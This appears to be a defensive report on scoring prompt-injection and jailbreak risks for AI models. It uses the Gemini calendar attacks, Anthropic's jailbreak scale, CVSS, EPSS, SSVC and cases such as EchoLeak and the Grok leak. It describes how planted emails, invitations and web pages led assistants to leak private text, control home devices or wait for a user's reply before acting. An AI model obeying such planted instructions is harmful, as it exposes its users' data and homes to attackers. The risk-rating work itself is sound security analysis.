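| Scenarios | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very High | Medium |
| Offensive messages, turning on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
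| Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very Low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very Low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios are rated High or above, which is 71%, although the paper reports 73%. The paper describes separate tests for only 11 of the 14. It relies on an earlier blog post for disinformation and applies the results of its spam and email tests to phishing and the worm.

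Rating a scenario by its highest impact can hide why it is serious. Opening the windows is rated Critical because someone could photograph the user at home, while the danger from burglars is only Severe. The method also rates what an attack might lead to. In the email theft test, the assistant sent out the subject of one email, but the rating is for the theft of sensitive email in general. This is reasonable for a severity rating, though a Critical result in the table isn't evidence that anyone took an entire mailbox.

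Several attacks needed two ordinary messages from the user. Gemini's design prevented one of its agents from starting another directly, so the attackers planted instructions for the assistant to wait for the user's next reply, such as "thanks". Nearly everybody might complete this extra step, so the method's lack of a score for the number of steps probably makes little difference here. The chance that an invitation reaches the calendar could matter more, because users can block invitations from strangers, although Nassi and colleagues argue that most users keep the default setting.

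#### How much the defences help

The second set of ratings assumes five defences: separating the agents' information, checking inputs and outputs, limiting how many tools run in a row, restricting what the assistant can do after it reads outside material, and comparing its behaviour with and without that material. Nassi and colleagues assume that getting past all of them would take a cluster of specialised processors, AI expertise, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The six likelihood scores then average:

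(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17

This is just below the 1.2 boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". If an attacker needed three weeks instead of several months, the preparation score would rise from 0 to 1 and the average to 1.33. The six scenarios that had fallen to Medium would then be High. Nobody measured how long an attack would take, so the improvement to Medium or below depends on one point in a set of assumed scores.

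Some of these defences would also ask the user to confirm an action, but the interaction score stays at 2, as if the user did nothing unusual. Nassi and colleagues say they don't want to rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses. Their caution seems justified, given how readily Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

#### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, met the researchers in March and sent a statement for the paper in June. It had assigned engineers to the problem and sped up work already under way. Besides asking users to confirm more actions, it improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in what the assistant reads.

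Google thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", and it neither accepted nor disputed the risk ratings. The attacks had opened the windows of a real apartment, so by "theoretical" Google may have meant that it knew of no victims.

Google reported that it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that its defences worked. This is good evidence that the defences stop the attacks in the paper, but weaker evidence that they stop new ones, because Google wrote the variations itself and published no success rates. A rater updating the scores would still have to guess how much harder an attack had become.

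### Scales for jailbreaks

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so rating one means judging what the model gives that user, such as help writing malicious software. The number of people who might click doesn't affect the rating.

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when it brought back its model Claude Fable 5, in the summer of 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to write it. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

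| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It greatly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools already do the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works at once and takes little skill | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find |

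If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0 (Informational). Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Critical). Raters can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but not lower it.

The running example would probably get CJS-0, because the planted email doesn't help anyone carry out a hacking task they couldn't do before. That rating would understate the harm of an attack with 500 victims, but Anthropic didn't design the scale for attacks on users.

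The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, proposed its own scale in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These are close to three of Anthropic's four axes.

### What carries over to attacks on users

Three features of Anthropic's scale could improve ratings of attacks such as the running example, though each needs some changes.

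#### Exponential bands

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. This suits attacks on users, because estimates of victims also vary by multiples. A rater could use bands that each cover a factor of ten:

| Band | Victims in one campaign | Version of the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 10 | Three clicks in turn (5 victims) |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | Only 1% of people click (50) |
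| 2 | 100 to 999 | Original version (500) |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | An image sends the data (5,000) |
| 4 | 10,000 or more | The model always obeys (10,000) |

Microsoft's table gives only two grades to these five attacks. The bands also make it easy to show uncertainty. With rough estimates, the running example's range of 75 to 3,350 victims spans bands 1 to 3. The rater can report this as "band 2, give or take one", whereas a score of "7.7" would imply more precision than the estimates support.

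The bands cover only the number of victims, so the rater would need a separate scale for the harm to each victim. The financial amounts in the Gemini study already rise by factors of ten and could be a starting point.

#### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Finding it today gives them nothing because every security scanner detects it, so the rating for the same behavior drops to CJS-0.

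Ordinary phishing is the baseline for the running example. In the ETH Zurich study, 4.14% of test emails led to a dangerous action. If an attacker sent a million phishing emails and half got through mail filters, there would be about 20,700 victims at that rate, far more than the 500 in the running example. But filters are designed to catch phishing, and the running example's email may contain no suspicious link, since the assistant creates the link later. If filters let through only 1.2% of the phishing emails, the two attacks would have about the same number of victims.

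This comparison can help estimate whether criminals would use the new attack. It shouldn't lower the harm rating, because the 500 people still lose their private text even if phishing would have harmed more. The attacker's gain over existing tools almost entirely determines how serious a jailbreak is, but for an attack on users it is only one factor in estimating likelihood.

A moving baseline has a drawback even for jailbreaks. If raters always compare new models with the best tools already available, each model may seem to add little danger while the total grows a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that a common approach across the industry might help.

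Log4Shell also shows that a rating needs a date. This applies equally to attacks whose success rate can change after a model update.

#### Raising the level when findings combine

Anthropic allows a higher level when a jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk. Teams that handle reports about assistants need a similar rule because different people may report different parts of the same attack.

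Suppose one researcher reports that planted text can make an assistant add an image to its answer, and another reports that the app loads outside images automatically. Neither report describes a theft, so a team might give both a low grade. Together, the two flaws let an attacker take private text from 5,000 people without anyone clicking anything. The team should rate the combination as well as each flaw, and link the reports so that nobody closes one without looking at the other.

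CVSS has a fixed rule for scoring such a chain, while Anthropic leaves the size of the increase to the rater. Judgement makes sense when nobody has tested the full attack, but once someone has, the measured result should replace it, even if that result is lower. A rule that only allows increases would keep the rating high after a test showed that the model almost never obeyed.

### Critics of the jailbreak scales

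Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four criteria "a solid foundation" but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak would get the same rating in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's servers, although it could do far more damage in the agent. Companies could adjust the rating to their own systems, but Resilient Cyber expects most wouldn't, because most never did this with CVSS.

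Anthropic says it wants developers and governments to be able to discuss how serious a jailbreak is in the same terms, and for that they need a rating of the technique itself. But a company deciding whether to switch off its own agent needs a different rating. In the running example, a law firm and a student have very different mailboxes. A vendor can rate the attack across all its users, but the firm still has to consider how a leak would harm its clients.

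A second objection concerns who controls the scale. Resilient Cyber compares the current arrangement to software vendors maintaining the system that scores their own flaws, and would prefer an organisation such as OWASP to run the scale. Its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so this isn't a neutral recommendation. OWASP isn't fully separate from AI companies either, as people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members of the project.

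The events of June 2026 partly support this objection. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly got past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Anthropic's tests then showed that several weaker models could do the same things. Soon afterwards, Anthropic proposed a scale on which a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0. The criterion is reasonable, but it would have supported Anthropic's side in that dispute, which is a good reason for outsiders to decide what counts as an existing tool.

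AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a problem that arises before any rating. Developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak report to the right team, so the article's own reports had to go through personal contacts. The article also notes that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a much more restricted one for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It attributes this difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

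Anthropic describes its scale as an early draft and has asked researchers, companies and governments for criticism. It also lets researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, although AI Frontiers notes that the programme doesn't pay them. Resilient Cyber's main concern is that every developer will end up with its own scale and every regulator with its own criteria, making ratings impossible to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal could make ratings easier to compare if developers adopt it in place of their own scales, but could otherwise add to the problem.

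The objection about control also applies to Microsoft's severity table, since Microsoft uses it to grade flaws in its own products. A researcher who thinks Microsoft has graded a report too low can at least check whether the attack needs a click. If the scale were based on the estimated number of victims, outsiders could check the grade only if the vendor published the rates it had used.

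## Checking a rating against exploitation data and real cases

The estimate of 500 victims assumes that somebody sends the emails. Records of past attacks can help a rater judge how likely that is, but very few exist for AI assistants, and people disagree about why.

### What EPSS predicts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new scores every day. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* lists the sources of evidence as honeypots (decoy computers that attract attackers), sensors that look for attacks in network traffic, and detection software on individual machines. This evidence shows attempts, whether or not they succeed. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that it covered around 12,000 flaws a month.

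A machine-learning model finds patterns that link this activity to facts about each flaw. These include the vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS metrics, published attack code and mentions online (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). FIRST trains the model on 12 months of data and tests it on the next two months. Version 5 came out in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, reports that version 5 got 0.633 and version 4 got 0.514 on a test where guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1.

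For ordinary software, EPSS can save a lot of work. FIRST compared two rules for choosing what to fix, using attacks observed in October 2023:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws fixed | Share of fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

EPSS does less well on recent flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores of 38,368 flaws from 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication. Forty of these flaws later entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included five. Twenty-one were on neither list. For flaws from early 2026, the CVSS list included four of the 11 that entered KEV and the EPSS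 list included three, but so many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 that a different way of breaking ties could have reversed this order.

Koscinski and colleagues are more critical. Fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied had an EPSS score above 50% before entering the catalogue. The 50% threshold seems too strict, since only about one in 1,000 of Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 flaws entered the catalogue at all, so a score of 10% would already be a strong warning.

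### Why EPSS fits hosted assistants badly

Microsoft's Copilot flaws mostly have very low EPSS scores. The scores below date from different days and come from the vulnerability databases GCVE (2025) and OffSeq (*CVE-2026-48561*), CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307 (GCVE-0-2026-24307)* (2026), and two pages by the security company STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-41090* (2026).

| Flaw | CVSS score from Microsoft | EPSS | Share of CVEs with a lower EPSS |
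|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | 9.3 | 7.2% | 94% |
| CVE-2025-59252 | 9.3 | 0.5% | 40% |
| CVE-2026-24307 | 9.3 | 0.8% | 52% |
| CVE-2026-41090 | 9.3 | 0.6% | 42% |
| CVE-2026-48561 | 9.6 | 0.8% | 56% |

The two Copilot flaws from March 2026 are similar, at 0.65% for CVE-2026-26136 and 0.43% for CVE-2026-26133.

We can learn little about the danger to users from these numbers, partly because EPSS can score a flaw only once it has a CVE. CERT/CC gave this in 2022 as one reason EPSS isn't useful to software suppliers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025 and published its CVE on 11 June, so the attack no longer worked on anyone by the time EPSS could score the flaw. EPSS forecasts are much more useful for software that customers update themselves, because many copies stay unpatched for months.

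The sensors are also in the wrong place to detect these attacks. A honeypot can imitate a web server, but it can't easily imitate Microsoft's hosted Copilot. The planted text arrives as an ordinary email, and the assistant processes it on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't see the traffic. The vendor can search its own logs, but it would have to know what to look for.

The score can also rise without any sign of an attack. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-32711* gives EchoLeak's EPSS as 4.6% in June 2026, and it rose to 7.2% by November, although CISA's entry still recorded no exploitation. The increase may be due to EPSS's switch to version 5, or to people continuing to write about a famous flaw. In other software, a rise can be a real warning. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe CVE-2025-68613, whose EPSS went from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days. The flaw entered the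 KEV catalogue less than two months later.

The rater needs the chance that someone attacks *before* the vendor fixes the flaw, and EPSS starts too late to provide it. Multiplying the running example's 500 victims by an EPSS score of 0.8% and expecting four victims would therefore be wrong.

### Running the example through SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that gives a priority instead of a numerical score. CISA (2022) publishes a version for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, though anyone can use it.

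| Question | Possible answers | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence of exploitation? | None, public proof of concept, active | None |
| Can an attacker automate it? | No, yes | Yes |
| How much control or information does the attacker get? | Partial, total | Partial |
| How much does it matter to the organisation's mission and to public well-being? | Low, medium, high | Medium |

A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack. Nobody has published one for this invented email, so the first answer is "none". But CISA's definition of a public proof of concept also covers flaws with a well-known method of exploitation, and a rater could argue that links carrying private data now qualify.

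The technical impact is partial because the attacker gets only some of the user's text, while "total" means complete control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system. An attack with a low random chance of gaining total control also counts as partial, but only if the attacker can't make enough attempts to overcome the odds. A model that follows the attacker's instructions 5% of the time wouldn't meet that condition, since an attacker can send a million emails.

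The hardest question is whether the attack can be automated. The answer is yes if an attacker can reliably automate reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery and exploitation. In the running example, an attacker needs only a list of addresses and one planted text to reach everyone. The click comes after the model has followed the planted text, so it arguably falls outside those four steps. But the team that applied SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws for Koscinski and colleagues answered no when an attack required specific user interaction, such as clicking a malicious link. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* advises assuming yes if nothing is known.

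For the last question, an email assistant supports essential work in many organisations and the public harm is minimal by CISA's definitions, so the answer is "medium". Financial losses count as more than minimal only if they are likely to bankrupt several people. If 50,000 people each lost $100, the harm would still be minimal, so this tree also gives little weight to the number of victims.

The result depends on the combination of answers. With partial impact, the tree gives:

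| Exploitation | Automatable | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Track | Track | Track |
| None | Yes | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | No | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public proof of concept | Yes | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | Yes | Attend | Attend | Act |

Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means doing the same while watching it more closely. Attend means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

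The running example gets a rating of Track. For an organisation of medium importance, the argument about automation doesn't affect the rating until someone exploits the flaw. If email were essential to the organisation's mission, as it might be at a law firm, the rating would be Track or Attend depending on how that argument was settled.

Automation has more influence in a newer CISA directive that sets deadlines for US federal agencies. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives these deadlines for a flaw that isn't in the KEV catalogue and affects a system that strangers can reach over the internet:

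| | Partial impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| Not automatable | 60 days | 14 days |
| Automatable | 14 days | 3 days |

If an assistant that reads email from strangers counts as publicly exposed, the running example gets 14 days. Two raters who disagree about automation and impact could choose anything from three to 60 days.

Both trees are for organisations that install fixes. A vendor that runs its own assistant is the only one that can fix it, so it shouldn't delay a fix because the result is Track.

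### Few attacks, or few detected

OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first, for the third year in a row. But as Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports, it wouldn't make the top ten at all if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. (The category includes injections by users themselves as well as planted text.)

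One explanation is that few criminals bother with these attacks, because ordinary phishing already works and stolen text is hard to turn into money. Researchers found many of the known flaws, and Microsoft credits one of its own staff with finding CVE-2026-24307. Attackers also have plenty of other flaws to choose from. Microsoft's July 2026 updates fixed 622 security issues, and NSFOCUS (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting two of them. Those two scored 7.8 and 5.3, while a Copilot flaw in the same batch scored 9.6 and had no known exploitation.

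The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody notices. The victim may see only a normal answer, and the logs can look normal too. Mascellino reports that the audit trail from the RovoBlast attack on Atlassian's assistant resembled ordinary research. Martinuz and Ceravolo warn that attackers may have exploited a flaw even if it isn't in the KEV catalogue.

OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because security teams "fight injection hard". That may be true, but it mainly explains why attacks fail, and the same reasoning could excuse a lack of evidence for almost any threat. Teams presumably fight sensitive information disclosure as well, yet it is second on the list and has plenty of recorded incidents. Classification may be part of the reason, since an injection that leaked data could be recorded as a data leak.

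Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the explanations. Suppose each theft has an independent 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one theft becomes public is then:

| Attack | Calculation | Chance that it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Mass campaign with 500 victims | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ | 99% |
| Theft from one executive | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |

If only one theft in 1,000 became public, the chance of seeing at least one public report from the mass campaign would fall to 39%. The lack of recorded incidents is therefore fairly good evidence against large campaigns, unless detection is extremely poor, but almost no evidence against targeted theft. A rater can reasonably give a mass campaign a low chance of happening before the fix, but shouldn't lower the estimate for the attack on the executive for the same reason.

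### Five disclosed cases

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show how vendors and public databases have rated assistant attacks that needed different amounts of help from the user.

EchoLeak let an attacker take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) classifies it as zero-click. A social media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* says the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. If that is right, the attack still depended on someone using Copilot in the ordinary way.

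**CVE-2026-24307** also exposed information through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft recorded that exploiting it required user interaction, but its one-sentence description leaves out what the user had to do.

**CVE-2026-48561** affected Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser on phones. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-48561*, when a user visited a malicious website, the site could make the browser send instructions to Copilot without asking the user to confirm.

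**RovoBlast** needed one click on a crafted link. The security company Varonis, which found it, called Rovo's defences against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent".

In **the Grok leak**, users' chats and other personal information went to an attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company Adversa hid encrypted instructions in a web page. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page to trigger them.

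| Case | What the user does | CVSS | Vendor's rating | Known exploitation | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Uses the assistant normally | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | Critical | None | Fixed in May 2025, 3 to 7 weeks after Microsoft reserved the CVE |
| CVE-2026-24307 | Something unspecified | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | Critical | None | Fixed by publication in January 2026; report date not public |
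| CVE-2026-48561 | Visits a malicious website | 9.6 (Microsoft) | Critical | None | Update available 54 days after Microsoft reserved the CVE |
| RovoBlast | Clicks one link | No published score found | No published rating found | None reported | Fixed by 10 August 2026 |
| Grok leak | Asks for a summary of a web page | No published score found | No published rating found | None reported | Reported in June 2026, still leaking in August |

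NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database. The times to fix are hard to compare because a vendor can reserve a CVE long after it receives a report. Microsoft, for example, reserved CVE-2026-24307 a day before publishing it.

Five cases with no known exploitation are also weak statistical evidence. Even if they were a random sample and someone had noticed every attack, attackers could be exploiting as many as 45% of such flaws, by the same calculation as for a model that resists every test.

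The Grok leak has no score, but it may be the case that leaves users most exposed. It needed only ordinary use and still worked about two months after the researcher reported it. Microsoft's three flaws are rated Critical, but Microsoft had a fix for each by the time it published the CVE.

### Which inputs explain the conflicts

Microsoft and NVD disagree by 1.8 points on both EchoLeak and CVE-2026-24307, for different reasons. They agree on every metric except these:

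| Flaw and scorer | User interaction | Scope | Integrity impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | None | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, NVD | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-24307, Microsoft | Required | Changed | High | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24307, NVD | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |

For EchoLeak, changing the scope raises NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low integrity impact raises it to 9.3. For CVE-2026-24307, requiring user interaction lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5, changing the scope then raises it to 7.4, and adding a high integrity impact raises it to 9.3. The integrity impact adds 1.9 points, almost twice what requiring user interaction subtracts, although Microsoft's title and description mention only information disclosure.

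Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over what Copilot writes as a loss of integrity, whereas NVD seems to have counted only the theft. A rater who applied Microsoft's view to the running example could argue that the unwanted link alters the summary. Rating that change as a low integrity impact would raise the example's score from 6.5 to 7.1.

CVE-2026-48561 scores 9.6 even though the attacker has to lure someone to a website, because Microsoft gave it a changed scope and the highest impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Without user interaction it would score 10, so near the top of the scale this requirement lowers the score by only 0.4.

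CISA's answers about automation are harder to explain. It called EchoLeak automatable but answered no for CVE-2026-24307 and, as MITRE's *Microsoft Edge Copilot Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records, for CVE-2026-48561. The need for user interaction could explain those two answers, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-59272* records another no for a Copilot flaw with the same CVSS metrics as EchoLeak, including no user interaction. CERT/CC also expects a yes for command injection, which is how Microsoft classifies CVE-2026-48561.

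If the new deadlines applied to CVE-2026-24307, CISA's "no" would give a federal agency 14 days instead of three to fix an exposed system. But Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and customers had nothing to install.

Some conflict between scoring systems is normal because severity, likelihood and priority are different things. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system on Microsoft flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. A CVSS score of 9.3 and a CISA record of no exploitation can both be right. But if two scorers give the same flaw different values for integrity or automation, at least one has probably misunderstood the attack or the definition.

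With the same metrics as the running example, RovoBlast would also score 6.5. But Varonis found that one click was usually enough, and the victim didn't have to ask for a summary first. Suppose an attacker emailed the link to 1 million people already logged in to Rovo, half the emails arrived, 10% of recipients clicked and the assistant always obeyed:

0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 victims

That is 100 times as many as in the running example.

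### Checking the rating with a second person

Two people should rate the attack separately before they compare answers. CERT/CC describes testing SSVC this way, with each analyst first working alone and noting the evidence for each decision. If the raters talk first, one may adopt the other's numbers.

They should then compare each step as well as the totals. Suppose two people rate the running example:

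| Step | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| The mail system delivers the message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The user asks for a summary | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The model obeys | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The user clicks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Victims per million emails** | **500** | **4,500** |

The totals differ by a factor of nine, but the raters disagree on only two steps. Rater B's 60% comes only from people who have the assistant switched on, although the attacker emails everyone. Correcting this error lowers B's estimate to 1,500. The disagreement about clicks is real, because A assumed a typical phishing lure and B assumed an attacker who had tested several. Averaging the two totals to get 2,500 would have kept B's error and hidden the disagreement about clicks, which the raters still need to resolve.

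The next job is to test whichever input contributes most to the uncertainty. If a rate could be wrong by a factor *f* in either direction, and the errors are independent, its share of the uncertainty is:

(ln *f*)² ÷ the sum of (ln *f*)² for all the uncertain rates

Suppose the rater's estimate of the model's obedience rate comes only from published tests and could be wrong by a factor of 10, while the summary and click rates could each be wrong by a factor of three. Squaring the natural log of each factor gives 5.3, 1.2 and 1.2. The obedience rate then accounts for 5.3 ÷ (5.3 + 1.2 + 1.2), or 69%, of the uncertainty, so testing the model comes first.

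If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, each contributes a third of the uncertainty, and the team should start with the one that is easiest to measure. That is probably the summary rate, because the vendor can count requests in its logs. Counting those requests and also testing 400 summaries would narrow the range from 75–3,350 victims to about 155–1,600.

Even a careful rating goes out of date. Microsoft originally listed CVE-2026-48561 as a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot phone apps. NVD's *CVE-2026-48561* shows that Microsoft changed the entry to Copilot in the Edge browser on 26 July, 12 days after publication, so anyone who had acted on the original entry might have updated the wrong app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA changed its rating of EchoLeak's technical impact from partial on 11 June to total on 14 June.

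A team should redo the rating whenever the model, its tools, the number of users or the evidence of exploitation changes. The person who approves a new model or tool is well placed to start the new rating, because no outsider will report a new flaw when an existing one becomes easier to exploit.

### The finished record

The record for the running example fits on one page:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
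| Attack | An email with hidden instructions makes the assistant show a link that carries private text |
| Applies to | The model version, tools and defences in use on the date of the rating |
| CVSS 3.1 | 6.5, Medium (5.3 to 7.4 if raters disagree about complexity or scope) |
| Chance per account | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005 |
| Victims per million emails | 500, with a range of 75 to 3,350 |
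| Typical harm | Loss of some private text, with an assumed average cost of $100 |
| Worst single target | An executive with merger terms in the mailbox: 5.3% chance of theft after 20 tailored emails, with a loss of about $1 million |
| Known exploitation | None; no EPSS score, because the flaw has no CVE |
| Chance of a mass campaign before the fix | 10% (assumed), which gives an average of 50 victims |
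| SSVC | No exploitation, automatable, partial impact, medium importance: Track |

The record should also state what would change it:

| Change | New result |
|---|---|
| A new model obeys 0.5% of the time | 50 victims per million |
| The app starts to summarise every inbox automatically | 2,500 victims per million |
| The app starts to load outside images | 5,000 victims per million; CVSS 7.5 if asking for a summary doesn't count as interaction |
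| The assistant gains the ability to send email without approval | 5,000 victims per million before any spread to contacts; CVSS of at least 7.1 |
| The attacker finds a text that always works | 10,000 victims per million |
| The number of accounts the attacker can reach doubles | Twice as many victims in total, but the same number per million |
| Someone launches a mass campaign | SSVC rises to Attend, and the expected number of victims rises from 50 to 500 per million |
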